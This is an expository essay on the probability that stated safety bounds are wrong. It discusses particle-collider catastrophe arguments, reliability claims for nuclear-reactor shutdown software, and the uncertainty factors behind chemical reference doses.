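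A factor of three matters much less than doubts about the assumptions. Kent (2000) pointed out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that anyone who claims a risk is below some tiny figure must be at least that confident in every assumption behind the claim. He found several assumptions that might fail. Iron might be a poor substitute for gold. Strangelets might live long enough to destroy the Earth but decay before reaching a star, which would invalidate the supernova bound. Physicists normally ignore a scenario that requires two or three unlikely hypotheses to be true, but when the Earth is at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is worth worrying about.

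The Brookhaven group replied that an assumption invalidating the bound does not make a strangelet any more likely. This is correct, so the chance of a false assumption is larger than the miss probability. If the supernova argument has a 1% chance of failing, the bound has a 1% chance of being unsupported, but even then the true risk could be far below it. Finding the miss probability also requires knowing how likely the risk is to exceed the bound when the argument fails, which neither group tried to estimate.

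### From numbers to "no danger"

The next dispute was about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN started up near Geneva in 2008. The main worry this time was black holes. Johnson describes how the safety argument changed in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, a process no one has observed. When a pioneer of the theory behind Hawking radiation questioned it in 2004, CERN commissioned more work.

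The result was a long paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". In the official safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues again relied on cosmic rays. They argued that nature has long produced collisions at higher energies than the LHC's and that stars and planets have survived them, so the LHC's collisions cannot be dangerous.

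Neither document gave a probability. Johnson reports that CERN's chief science officer said officials were told to call the probability zero instead of very small. At a colloquium, John Ellis, who co-wrote the safety report, agreed with a questioner who praised him for avoiding the word "probability". Apart from public relations, one reason to avoid it was that readers of the RHIC reports had mistaken upper bounds for estimates. But "no danger" is still a bound, stated without a figure or the probability that it is wrong.

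Mangano did mention a figure in a talk at Oxford, a chance of less than 1 in 10^40 that a certain kind of white dwarf star would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. This figure shows how strongly the star's survival counts against the danger if the astrophysics is right. It is not the probability of disaster, which also depends on the chance that the astrophysics is wrong.

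### What a flaw adds to one in a billion

Ord and colleagues used the LHC as the test case for their argument that a report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the disaster X if the safety argument is sound (A). In their example, two guesses of one in a thousand turn a reported one in a billion into just over one in a million. The two terms of that sum are very unequal:

P(X | A) × P(A) = 10^−9 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000000001

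P(X | not A) × P(not A) = 10^−3 × 10^−3 = 0.000001

Even if analysts reduced the first term to zero, the total would fall by only a tenth of one percent. A claim that disaster is impossible therefore doesn't show that the total is zero, since it means only that P(X | A) is zero.

A possible flaw in the argument affects a strong bound more than a weak one. With the same two guesses, the flaw term is about 50,000 times the strongest lunar bound for RHIC, but only a tenth of the weak bound of 1 in 100,000.

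To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its *theory*, its *model* and its *calculations*. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model specifies the positions and masses of the bodies and which of them to include, and the calculations work out the path. If T, M and C mean that each of these is good enough for the purpose, then

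P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The second factor is conditional because a model built on a bad theory is less likely to be adequate. They assume that arithmetic errors are equally likely whatever the theory.

Each part has failed in serious work. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that left out heating by radioactive decay, which nobody then knew about. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program gave results in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

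### Whether error rates carry over

Ord and colleagues' main evidence on how often papers are flawed is the estimated retraction rate of 0.1% to 1% for biomedical papers. They add that honest error accounted for 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002. For arithmetic errors, they use hospital drug charts, where 1–2% of doses are wrong even though lives depend on them. They assume that risk analysts are more careful, but not vastly so, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

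The supernova argument for RHIC takes around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the bound on risk that the argument supports.

These rates apply only roughly to collider safety reports. Such a report gets more hostile scrutiny than an ordinary paper, which should make surviving errors rarer, but it is also longer and draws on less settled physics, which should make them more common. Many errors are also harmless. Johnson cites a finding, reported by Ord and colleagues, that about 11% of statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, and suggests that a safety assessment might have a one-in-ten chance of error. But most of those mistakes were in rounding or copying, and few mistakes of that kind would make a dangerous experiment look safe.

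The record of the collider arguments themselves seems a better guide to how likely a bound is to be wrong. The 1999 assurance about black holes held for two years. In 2007 a magnet for the LHC burst during a test because its designers and four engineering reviews had missed a "very simple balance of forces", as the director of the laboratory that built it put it. Kent's own paper misstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, and he corrected it twelve years later.

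Ord and colleagues give most weight to a flaw that the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found in 2005. Some collider arguments treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. The problem is clearest for *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light. The RHIC report had put this risk below 2 in 10^26 because an enormous number of cosmic-ray collisions had not set it off, but nobody would be here to notice if one had.

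When RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead to bound the risk. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 1 in 10^12 per year. Over ten years, that bound adds up to about 500 trillion times the one the RHIC report had given for vacuum decay.

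Given this record, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw looks low, but none of the flaws revealed a real danger. The record is therefore a reason to raise the estimate of P(not A) and some reason to lower the estimate of P(X | not A). The risk from a flawed argument depends only on the product of the two.

### Replies to the argument

Ord and colleagues address the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. They reply that a tiny probability has almost no room to fall. They also compare a rise from 10% to 10.001% with one from 0.001% to 0.002%. Both are increases of 0.001 percentage points, but the second doubles the risk.

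Others object that the same argument could rule out dropping a pencil, since nobody can be certain that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without some plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two chances cancel. Some physicists similarly joked that quantum mechanics gives the LHC a minuscule chance of producing dragons. Johnson points out that the LHC's critics had a specific mechanism in mind, which physicists themselves had proposed.

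An argument for a bound on risk always has some chance of being flawed, so "Probing the Improbable" recommends adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The paper cites Giddings and Mangano's case as a good example of this approach. Several theories imply that small black holes decay. If small black holes don't decay, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, so charged ones from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and already done any harm they could. If both arguments fail, either black holes would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

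It is hard to show that such arguments are independent. Kent noted that the bounds from the Moon and the supernovae use some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments they are meant to back up. If two arguments both depend on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that they fail together is at least 1 in 10,000, however good the rest of each argument is. The *Reactor Safety Study* faced the same problem with control rods that might jam at the same time.

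The strongest objection is that nobody knows the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede this and ask instead how low that chance would have to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They call it "overly bold" to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and conclude that the safety report should not be the last word.

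But their own introductory example used 0.1% for P(X | not A), also without an argument. With that value the LHC would pass, at about 650 expected deaths. With one in a million it would pass easily, at less than one. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand instead of one in 10,000, the LHC would fail again at 0.1%. Assuming that a flaw means certain disaster, as engineers sometimes do for shutdown software, would rule out almost any experiment. The formula shows convincingly that the reported figure is not the risk, but a decision-maker can't use it to judge whether the risk is acceptable until somebody defends a value for P(X | not A). For the LHC, that would mean asking physicists which flaws are plausible and what would follow from each.

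Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take a report's figure of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

### Judging the people as well as the physics

Lawyers have had to ask how a court could use such bounds. The American judge Richard Posner concluded from a cost-benefit analysis in 2004 that RHIC was probably not worth the risk. Johnson found that no suit against the LHC had reached a decision on the merits, partly because CERN has legal immunity in its host countries. He advises judges not to rely on a calculated probability that is much smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. He says they should consider who wrote the safety case, what they stood to gain and how complicated their reasoning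 is, since a long chain of judgement calls leaves more room for bias than a simple calculation.

There was reason to be suspicious of the safety reviews. Four of the five people who wrote the LHC report were physicists from CERN's theory division. Ellis later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion", though he added that the community was entitled to see CERN defend its arguments. The physicist Francesco Calogero complained in 2000 that colleagues who discussed RHIC's safety seemed more worried about public relations than about objectivity.

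However, reviewers can have interests on both sides. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that CERN could have gained from a delay at RHIC, yet the CERN theorists declared their rival safe. They may have been generous, or thinking of CERN's own plans to collide heavy nuclei, which would face the same objection. A judge who follows Johnson's advice can decide how far to trust a safety report, but she will still have no figure for the risk if the report is wrong. Kent, Calogero and Ord and colleagues would all add a second team to look for flaws in the case for safety, which would at least show how well that case withstands a determined attempt to refute it.

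## Software that shuts down a reactor

Engineers can run a shutdown program through thousands of simulated emergencies and count its failures, but they can't test a collider this way to see how often it would destroy the Earth. The bounds they need for software are also much less extreme, often no lower than 1 in 10,000. A miss probability, the chance that the stated bound is wrong, should therefore be easier to obtain for software than for a collider. Even so, the people who write standards for such software have mostly not used one.

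### Safety integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for computer-based systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, IEC 61508, defines four *safety integrity levels*. For a function that a plant needs only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, each level is a range of average probability of failure on demand. Level 1 runs from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, level 2 from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and so on to level 4, which ends at 1 in 100,000. An engineer who puts a system at level 2 is therefore stating an interval bound.

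IEC (2010) published the second edition, which replaced the 1998 edition and is still current. The vote on the first part of a third edition was due to close in November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

Bloomfield and colleagues checked the 1998 edition of the standard for how confident an engineer must be before claiming a level. The part on software did not contain the word "confidence". The part on hardware called for at least 70% confidence in failure-rate data, but the standard did not specify how confident anyone should be that a whole system belonged in its band. The main changes that IEC lists for the first part of the third edition concern artificial intelligence, security, and the competence and independence of the people who do the checking, and do not include a required confidence.

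Omitting the confidence level matters because the same evidence supports many different claims. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) returns to the program that handles 4,602 demands without a failure. That record gives 99% confidence that the program fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, but also 90% confidence in a limit of 1 in 2,000 and 50% confidence in a limit of about 1 in 7,000. An engineer who doesn't have to state the confidence can choose whichever claim the customer wants. Littlewood asked his audience whether they would fly in a plane if the regulator was only 0.1% confident that its control software met the target of one failure in a billion hours.

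According to the draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the probability of *systematic* failures, which come from mistakes in design and include all software failures, "cannot in general be quantified". An engineer may still treat the target as achieved after meeting all the standard's requirements, so following the procedure takes the place of stating the probability of missing it.

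Littlewood cites rough estimates that software in cars and aircraft causes a dangerous failure only about once in 10 million hours per system. But those estimates come from years of use, and a regulator has to decide before a program goes into use. A company that has written reliable software before can't assume that its next program will be reliable too.

### Sizewell B

British regulators faced this decision in the early 1990s over Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. Either of its two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on software, and the secondary one is simpler and hard-wired. Together they were supposed to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. Under the original plan, the primary system was to fail at most once in 10,000 demands and the secondary at most once in 1,000.

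The nuclear industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported, with high enough confidence, a figure of 1 in 10,000 for the software. Much of the disagreement came from doubts about how well the software had been developed. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the primary system, partly because a stronger claim, 1 in 10,000, now seemed justified for the secondary system. The regulators accepted the weaker figure for the primary system and licensed the reactor.

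The product of the two figures stayed at 1 in 10 million. (Multiplying them assumes that the systems fail independently, and Bishop and colleagues note that the full argument also considered how often different emergencies arise and which ones each system covers.) The review had in effect moved a factor of ten in claimed reliability from the primary system to the secondary one, which helped only if the secondary system's new figure deserved more confidence than the primary system's old one.

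After the reactor was licensed, engineers tested the software on many realistic demands, and the results supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence. By 2007 nobody had reported a software failure in operation, though this is weak evidence because a plant so rarely needs its protection system. The decision seems to have been good. But Littlewood, who called the regulators honest and extremely competent, could not find out how confident they had been in either figure or how confident they had needed to be. As far as he could tell, they had some confidence in 1 in 10,000 but not enough, so they claimed 1 in 1,000 and treated it as true.

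### The worst case behind a bound

Bloomfield and colleagues asked when that reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert says only that the failure probability p is below y, and that the chance of this being wrong is x. She won't say anything about how her belief spreads out on either side of y. Her expected risk is the average of p, and it has two parts:

- With probability 1 − x the bound holds, and p is at most y.
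- With probability x the bound is wrong, and p is at most 1.

Therefore

expected risk ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

The expected risk reaches this limit if the expert puts all her belief at two points, y and 1. The limit is the flawed-argument formula from the collider debate, with the added assumption that failure is certain if the bound is wrong. She can use x + y − xy in the plant's calculations as if it were the true failure probability, knowing it is not too low.

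For small numbers the last term hardly matters, so the limit is roughly the claim plus the doubt. To support 1 in 1,000, an expert therefore needs both to be below 1 in 1,000. Solving x + y − xy = 0.001 for x gives the confidence she must have in each possible claim:

| Claim | Confidence needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| Below 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% |
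| Below 1 in 100,000 | 99.901% |
| Never fails | 99.9% |

The third row shows a kind of argument that Bloomfield and colleagues had seen in real safety cases, including the one for Sizewell B. An engineer argues for a bound of 1 in 10,000 but, as a precaution, claims only 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the weaker claim is justified only if the engineer is 99.91% sure of the stronger one.

Tightening a bound on risk does little to lower the expected risk if the doubt about the bound stays the same. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that the software's risk of failure is at most 1 in 100,000, and so feels entitled to be certain that it is at most 1 in 1,000. Her expected risk could be as high as 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 1 in 100. That is ten times the figure she wants to claim, and almost all of it comes from her 1% doubt. Even if she were 99% confident that the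 software never fails, her expected risk could still be as high as 1 in 100.

Her conclusion may still be right. If she is wrong about 1 in 100,000, the system might fail once in 5,000 demands instead of every time, and the expected risk would be tiny. The claim of 1 in 1,000 holds if the failure probability, averaged over the cases where she is wrong, is below about 1 in 10. But she hasn't said that it is, and a reader can't work out how bad a miss would be from the bound and the miss probability.

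This reasoning does not work for stricter targets. An expert who needs to support a target of 1 in 100,000 would have to be more than 99.999% sure of an even stricter bound. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

### Twelve assessors

The effect of doubt therefore depends on how an expert's belief is distributed above the bound. Bloomfield and colleagues imagined assessors whose beliefs were all lognormal with a peak at 0.003, well inside level 2. If such an assessor's confidence in level 2 or better drops below about 67%, the mean passes 0.01 and enters the level 1 band. The 70% confidence that the standard requires for hardware data would be only just enough. Under the worst-case formula, the expert's doubt alone has to be below 1% to keep the mean below 0.01.

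They also asked twelve experts from several European countries, all familiar with safety-rated systems, to judge the failure probability of one safety function from a published nuclear case study. The experts gave their judgements four times: after a 20-minute presentation, after privately receiving any further information they had asked for, after a group presentation of everything the others had been told, and after a discussion in which they could compare their decisions.

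Three of the twelve doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it was at level 2 or better. Yet the average failure probability implied by their beliefs was 0.01, the boundary between levels 2 and 1. A regulator who heard only "level 2, with 90% confidence" would probably not guess that the expected risk was as high as level 2 allows.

The nine assessors' answers are also evidence that the worst case is more pessimistic than experts' real beliefs. With x = 0.1 and y = 0.01, the formula gives an expected risk of up to 0.109, about eleven times the 0.01 they actually gave. Since they had 10% doubt, an average of 0.01 means they must have thought that a system outside the band would fail, on average, at most about once in ten demands.

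But those figures leave out the three doubters. If they had put the failure probability at an average of, for illustration, 0.1, the mean for all twelve experts would be about 0.03, well inside level 1. Nobody knew the true value, so the experiment can't show which group was closer to it. Bloomfield and colleagues used it mainly to support their assumption that experts' beliefs are lopsided, and an experiment with twelve people and one system can't support much more than that.

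They conclude that an assessor who thinks a system is most likely at one level should usually claim the level below. They suggest going down two or more levels when the argument rests mainly on expert judgement and on having followed a good development process.

### Limits on how wrong the claim can be

An obvious complaint about the worst case is that hardly any real system fails every time. An expert could answer it by adding a limit on her error. Suppose she is sure that her claim of 1 in 10,000 is not wrong by more than a factor of 100, so that the system fails at worst once in 100 demands. The expected risk is then at most

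(1 − x) × 0.0001 + x × 0.01

and it stays below 1 in 1,000 as long as x is below about 9%. The confidence she needs in her claim falls from 99.91% to about 91%.

Bloomfield and colleagues mention such limits but call them harder to defend. The expert has to be practically certain of the limit. If she is only 99% sure of it, and the remaining 1% could mean certain failure, the expected risk could again reach about 1 in 100. So the limit helps only if the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for the original claim, as it may be for some systems. For example, a mistake in a rarely used part of a program can't affect demands that never reach that part.

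Another remedy is to allow for the possibility that the software is perfect. If the expert gives this a probability p₀, that much of the belief the worst case had placed at y moves to zero, and the limit becomes x + y − (x + p₀)y. On its own this barely lowers the limit, because the doubt x is unchanged. For an expert who is 99% sure of a bound of 1 in 2,000, a 50% chance of perfection lowers the worst case only from 0.0105 to 0.0102.

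### Testing without failures

Tests do much more, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. Bishop and colleagues worked out the worst case for an expert who states a bound y and a doubt x and then sees n demands without a failure. It again puts all her belief at two points, but the second is now some value z below 1, bad enough to matter but not so bad that the tests would probably have exposed it:

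expected risk = [y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

where z takes whatever value makes the result largest. For a bound of 1 in 2,000, or 0.0005, the worst cases are:

| Failure-free demands | 90% sure at first | 95% sure at first | 99% sure at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
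| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

An expert who starts out 99% sure can support a claim of 1 in 1,000 after ten failure-free demands, and one who starts out 90% sure can do so after a hundred. By the same formula, the worst case for the expert who was 99% confident in 1 in 100,000 falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,200 after only four failure-free demands.

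These numbers are small compared with the 4,602 demands in the earlier example because most of the confidence comes from the expert's initial judgement. The tests only have to rule out the very bad systems that made up most of the expected risk. If her initial 99% confidence was unjustified, ten tests won't reveal it. She also has to state that confidence without considering the tests, or she would count the same evidence twice.

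The expected risk in this calculation never falls below y, however many demands the system survives, because the worst case puts all the favourable belief exactly at the bound. But if the expert is 90% sure of the bound because she is 90% sure that the software has no faults at all, the worst case after 1,000 failure-free demands is about 1 in 26,000 instead of 1 in 1,900.

Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable judging whether a program is perfect than judging very small failure rates, because a simple design and a formal proof of correctness are direct evidence of perfection. This can only apply to small programs. Littlewood reports that even in safety-critical industries, one fault per thousand lines of code counts as first class, so an expert can't claim that a large program is perfect. He adds that large programs can still be reliable, since more than 60% of the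 faults in one old study of IBM software each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use.

Later researchers call this approach *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend. The analyst then considers every probability distribution consistent with them, updates each on the test results and reports the most pessimistic answer. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve the problem for an assessor who divides the range from 0 to 1 into any number of intervals and gives each a probability. They also allow for some test failures and ask how likely the software is to survive a given number of future demands.

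As the intervals become narrower, their worst case approaches the answer that ordinary Bayesian updating would give with a full distribution. The bound x + y − xy is so harsh largely because the expert has said so little, and she can make it less harsh by saying more, if she has grounds to. But Bishop and colleagues warn that experts are very poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution, where more detail would help most.

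Salako and Muhammad also stress that what counts as "conservative" depends on the quantity being estimated. The distribution that is most pessimistic about surviving the next thousand demands is generally not the one that is most pessimistic about a bound on the failure probability. Analysts therefore can't work out one worst case and use it for every purpose. They also can't safely multiply the worst-case figures for two protection systems, such as those at Sizewell B, unless their doubts about the two are independent.

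All these calculations also assume that each test is independent of the last. Salako and Zhao (2022) dropped that assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Failures often come in clusters. For example, a self-driving car may make one mistake after another when road conditions suddenly change. If an assessor suspects clustering and starts with too little confidence, a long run without failures will eventually make her less confident that the software is reliable enough. In some of their scenarios, she would be more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none. One reason may be that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, whereas a run without failures is consistent with both a good system and a bad one that has not yet had its first cluster.

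Littlewood gives a similar example in which the testers may be missing failures. For an assessor with one set of starting beliefs, more than 17,000 failure-free tests lowered confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 67%. A perfect record could mean that the software is good or that the checking is defective, and this assessor thought that defective checking and bad software tended to go together. Littlewood was not sure how often such cases would arise in practice, but he saw no good reason to rule them out.

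### A second argument

If testing may rest on a false assumption, engineers can add an argument that rests on a different one. They call this a *multi-legged argument*. The safety case for Sizewell B's software had two legs, one covering the quality of its production and the other an independent examination of the finished product. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) estimated how much a second leg increases confidence in a dependability claim.

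They start with a single leg based on testing. If its assumptions are true, the tests leave a 10% chance that the claim is false. The assumptions themselves have a 10% chance of being false, in which case the claim is assumed to be false too. The total doubt is at most 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19, so the leg gives 81% confidence. (The calculation has the same form as x + y − xy.)

Now they add a second testing leg with different assumptions but the same strength. What matters is the chance that both sets of assumptions are false:

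| Second leg | Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81% |
| Testing, always wrong when the first leg is | 10% | 81% |
| Testing, partly dependent | 5% | 85.5% |
| Testing, no more joint failures than by chance | 1% | 89.1% |
| Proof of correctness, independent | 1% | 98.1% |

The last row has the highest confidence because a valid proof would make the claim certain, while a second round of testing, in Bloomfield and Littlewood's cautious version, adds nothing when the first was sound. But it is hard to believe that the testing and the proof would fail independently. They point out that an engineer who finds that the tests did not represent real use may also suspect that the team misunderstood the requirements, on which the proof depends. If the chance that both fail is 5% instead of 1%, confidence with the proof falls to 94.5%.

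None of these figures is close to the 99.91% required in the worst case. If the claim is 1 in 1,000, 98.1% confidence still allows an expected risk of about 1 in 50. A second argument is a good guard against a mistaken assumption, but unlike failure-free tests, it doesn't limit how bad the system could be. In the more detailed model that Littlewood describes, adding a favourable second argument to a favourable first one sometimes lowers confidence in the claim, which surprised the researchers.

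### As confident as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". After the licensing of Sizewell B, a government advisory committee set up a study group on safety-critical computers. Its members discussed also requiring assessors to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" that a system has reached the required level of safety. Under this duty, a company would have to keep checking and testing a system until further work was no longer worth its cost, even if the figure it claimed already met the target.

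The group's 1998 report recommended that regulators formally recognise the importance of confidence in deciding whether a safety case is adequate. According to Bishop and colleagues, nobody had adopted the proposed duty by 2011. But the principles that the British nuclear regulator reissued in 2006 do require "confidence-building". A team independent of the suppliers must check the finished software, and the test programme must be independently assessed. The Ministry of Defence's 2007 standard explains high, medium and low confidence only in words.

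Bloomfield and colleagues defend the duty to be confident by arguing that greater confidence lowers the expected risk. When an assessor's belief is lopsided, good test results cut off the high failure rates that pull up her average, even though nobody has changed the software. But bad results raise the average, and before testing, an assessor who reasons consistently must expect them to raise it by as much as good results lower it. Testing makes a plant safer because its owner can repair or reject the systems that do badly, so a duty to be confident is useful only if it also obliges companies to act on bad results.

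It could also take a lot of work. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that engineers spent 100 person-years checking about 20,000 lines of software for a Paris railway line. As a less laborious alternative, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving a new system a provisional level low enough to allow for the initial doubt, then raising it after a period of operation without failures. The risk analysis would then have to count the extra danger to the public during that period.

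## Safe doses and food safety limits

Regulators of pesticides, solvents and food contaminants have to set limits for hundreds of substances, mostly from experiments on rats and mice, so they use a standard rule. The resulting limits are bare bounds, with no stated miss probability. But because regulators apply the same rule each time, analysts can estimate how often it fails and use that to work out a miss probability for the limits.

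### How a reference dose is built

For effects other than cancer, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a *reference dose*, which it defines as a daily exposure that is "likely to be without appreciable lifetime risk" of harm to people, including susceptible groups (quoted in Varshavsky and colleagues, 2023, *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered in chemical risk assessment*).

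To find a safe dose, toxicologists give groups of animals different doses and look for the highest dose at which they detect no harm, the *no-effect dose*. According to *Assessing the Safety of Pesticides in Food*, the agency typically divides this dose by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. A no-effect dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day becomes a reference dose of 0.05. If infants or other groups may need extra protection, the agency can divide by as much as 1,000 in total.

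Whether a dose counts as having "no effect" depends on the size of the study. If none of ten animals falls ill at a dose, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, compared with 6% if none of fifty does. A small study therefore tends to give a higher no-effect dose than a large one, and so a less cautious limit. EFSA's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (2022) gives upper bounds on the effect at the no-effect doses of 11 substances. The upper bound on the extra share of animals affected was 2.7% for thyroid changes from the insecticide spinosad, but 29% for cataracts from the fungicide famoxadone.

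Many assessors now start from a *benchmark dose* instead. They fit a curve to the animal data, choose a size of effect, such as a lesion in 10% more animals than usual, and read off the dose that causes it. To be cautious, they use the lower 95% confidence limit on that dose. The stated probability that this limit is wrong covers only statistical error in the animal experiment. Nobody knows how much confidence to place in the result after an assessor divides the limit by 100.

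### Upper bounds on cancer risk

The EPA treats most cancer-causing chemicals differently, assuming that no dose is entirely safe. An analyst finds the lower confidence limit on the dose that gives an extra 10% of animals a tumour, converts it to a human dode and draws a straight line from that point down to zero. The slope of the line is the extra risk per unit of dose.

Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, work through an example with stomach tumours in mice. They extrapolate linearly from a 10% risk at 0.22 milligrams per kilogram per day, so a hundredth of that dose, 0.0022, has an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000.

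The agency calls such an estimate a *plausible upper bound*, meaning that the true risk is unlikely to be higher and may be much lower, or even zero. The agency has also described the bound as approximately a 95% confidence limit. But the 95% comes from the animal data and doesn't cover the chance that people are more sensitive than mice, or that the straight line underestimates the risk at low doses. The word "plausible" therefore doesn't give readers a probability that the true risk exceeds the bound.

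### Why a bare limit may be enough

A regulator can apply the standard rule with little more than one good animal study and some division. Two officials who start from the same study and use the same factors reach the same limit, whoever makes the chemical, and a company can predict the result before it applies. If every limit needed its own panel of experts to judge the uncertainty, regulators would issue far fewer limits, and people would go on being exposed to chemicals that didn't yet have one. EFSA alone publishes more than 500 scientific assessments and reports a year, according to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019).

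The rule is also cautious at most steps, and for many decisions an official needs to know only that. If people swallow a thousandth of the reference dose, a better estimate of the uncertainty would not change what anyone does. Chiu and Slob want to replace the rule, but they agree it suits cases where exposure is far below the limit.

Chiu (2020), in *Recent Probabilistic and Computational Advances in Dose-Response Assessment*, turns this into a screening procedure. If exposure is less than a tenth of the traditional reference dose, the assessor stops there. Otherwise, the assessor calculates a limit with a stated confidence and compares exposure with that. A margin of ten is enough because traditional limits are rarely more than ten times higher than limits calculated this way. Chiu knows this only because he and his colleagues had checked more than a thousand of them, so even the case for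 screening with limits that have no stated confidence depends on someone having measured how cautious the traditional method is.

### What a factor of ten covers

Chiu mainly objects that the factors are "assumed to be conservative, but unclear by how much". He asks what the factor of 10 for differences between people means. The most sensible reading is that, for most chemicals, sensitive people are no more than ten times as sensitive as typical people, but the rule doesn't define "most" or "sensitive".

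The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme reanalysed data on how much people differ in their responses to various chemicals. Chiu uses the results to fill in the definitions:

| Who counts as sensitive | Ratio to a typical person, middle estimate | Ratio that covers 95% of chemicals | Share of chemicals that a factor of 10 covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive 5% of people | 3.4 | 14 | about 90% |
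| Most sensitive 1% of people | 5.7 | 42 | about 70% |

For a chemical with no specific information available, the factor of 10 therefore has a miss probability of roughly 10% or 30%, depending on whom the regulator means to protect. This estimate did not require asking the officials who chose the factor how sure they were.

The other factors also differ in how cautious they are, and assessors use more of them for some chemicals than for others. Castorina and Woodruff, in *Assessment of potential risk levels*, estimated that the risk at existing EPA limits ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 1,000. So a reader who sees that people receive twice the limit for one chemical and half the limit for another can't tell which exposure is more dangerous. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell had the same objection to comparing plausible upper bounds.

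A limit alone also doesn't show an official how much good lowering exposure would do. Suppose a water company is slightly over the limit and could meet it only at great cost. To weigh that cost, the official needs the expected number of people who would be spared harm. Chiu and Slob point out that the traditional method allows an assessor to say only that she cannot exclude a risk. Below the limit, the method gives no information about the benefit of reducing exposure. Varshavsky and colleagues write that regulators typically treat exposure below the limit as posing zero risk, though the EPA defines that risk only as not appreciable.

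### Turning the factors into distributions

The World Health Organization's programme published a method in 2014 that keeps the steps of the old rule but replaces each factor with a probability distribution. Chiu and Slob set out the theory behind it. The regulator first makes three choices that the old rule left vague:

- the size of effect that matters, such as a 5% loss of body weight
- the share of people who may suffer an effect of at least that size, such as 1%
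- the confidence that the share will be no larger, such as 95%.

The share concerns differences between people (aleatory uncertainty), and the confidence concerns gaps in the assessor's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

The quantity to estimate is the *target human dose*, at which exactly the chosen share of people would suffer the chosen effect:

target human dose = animal dose / (B × S × V)

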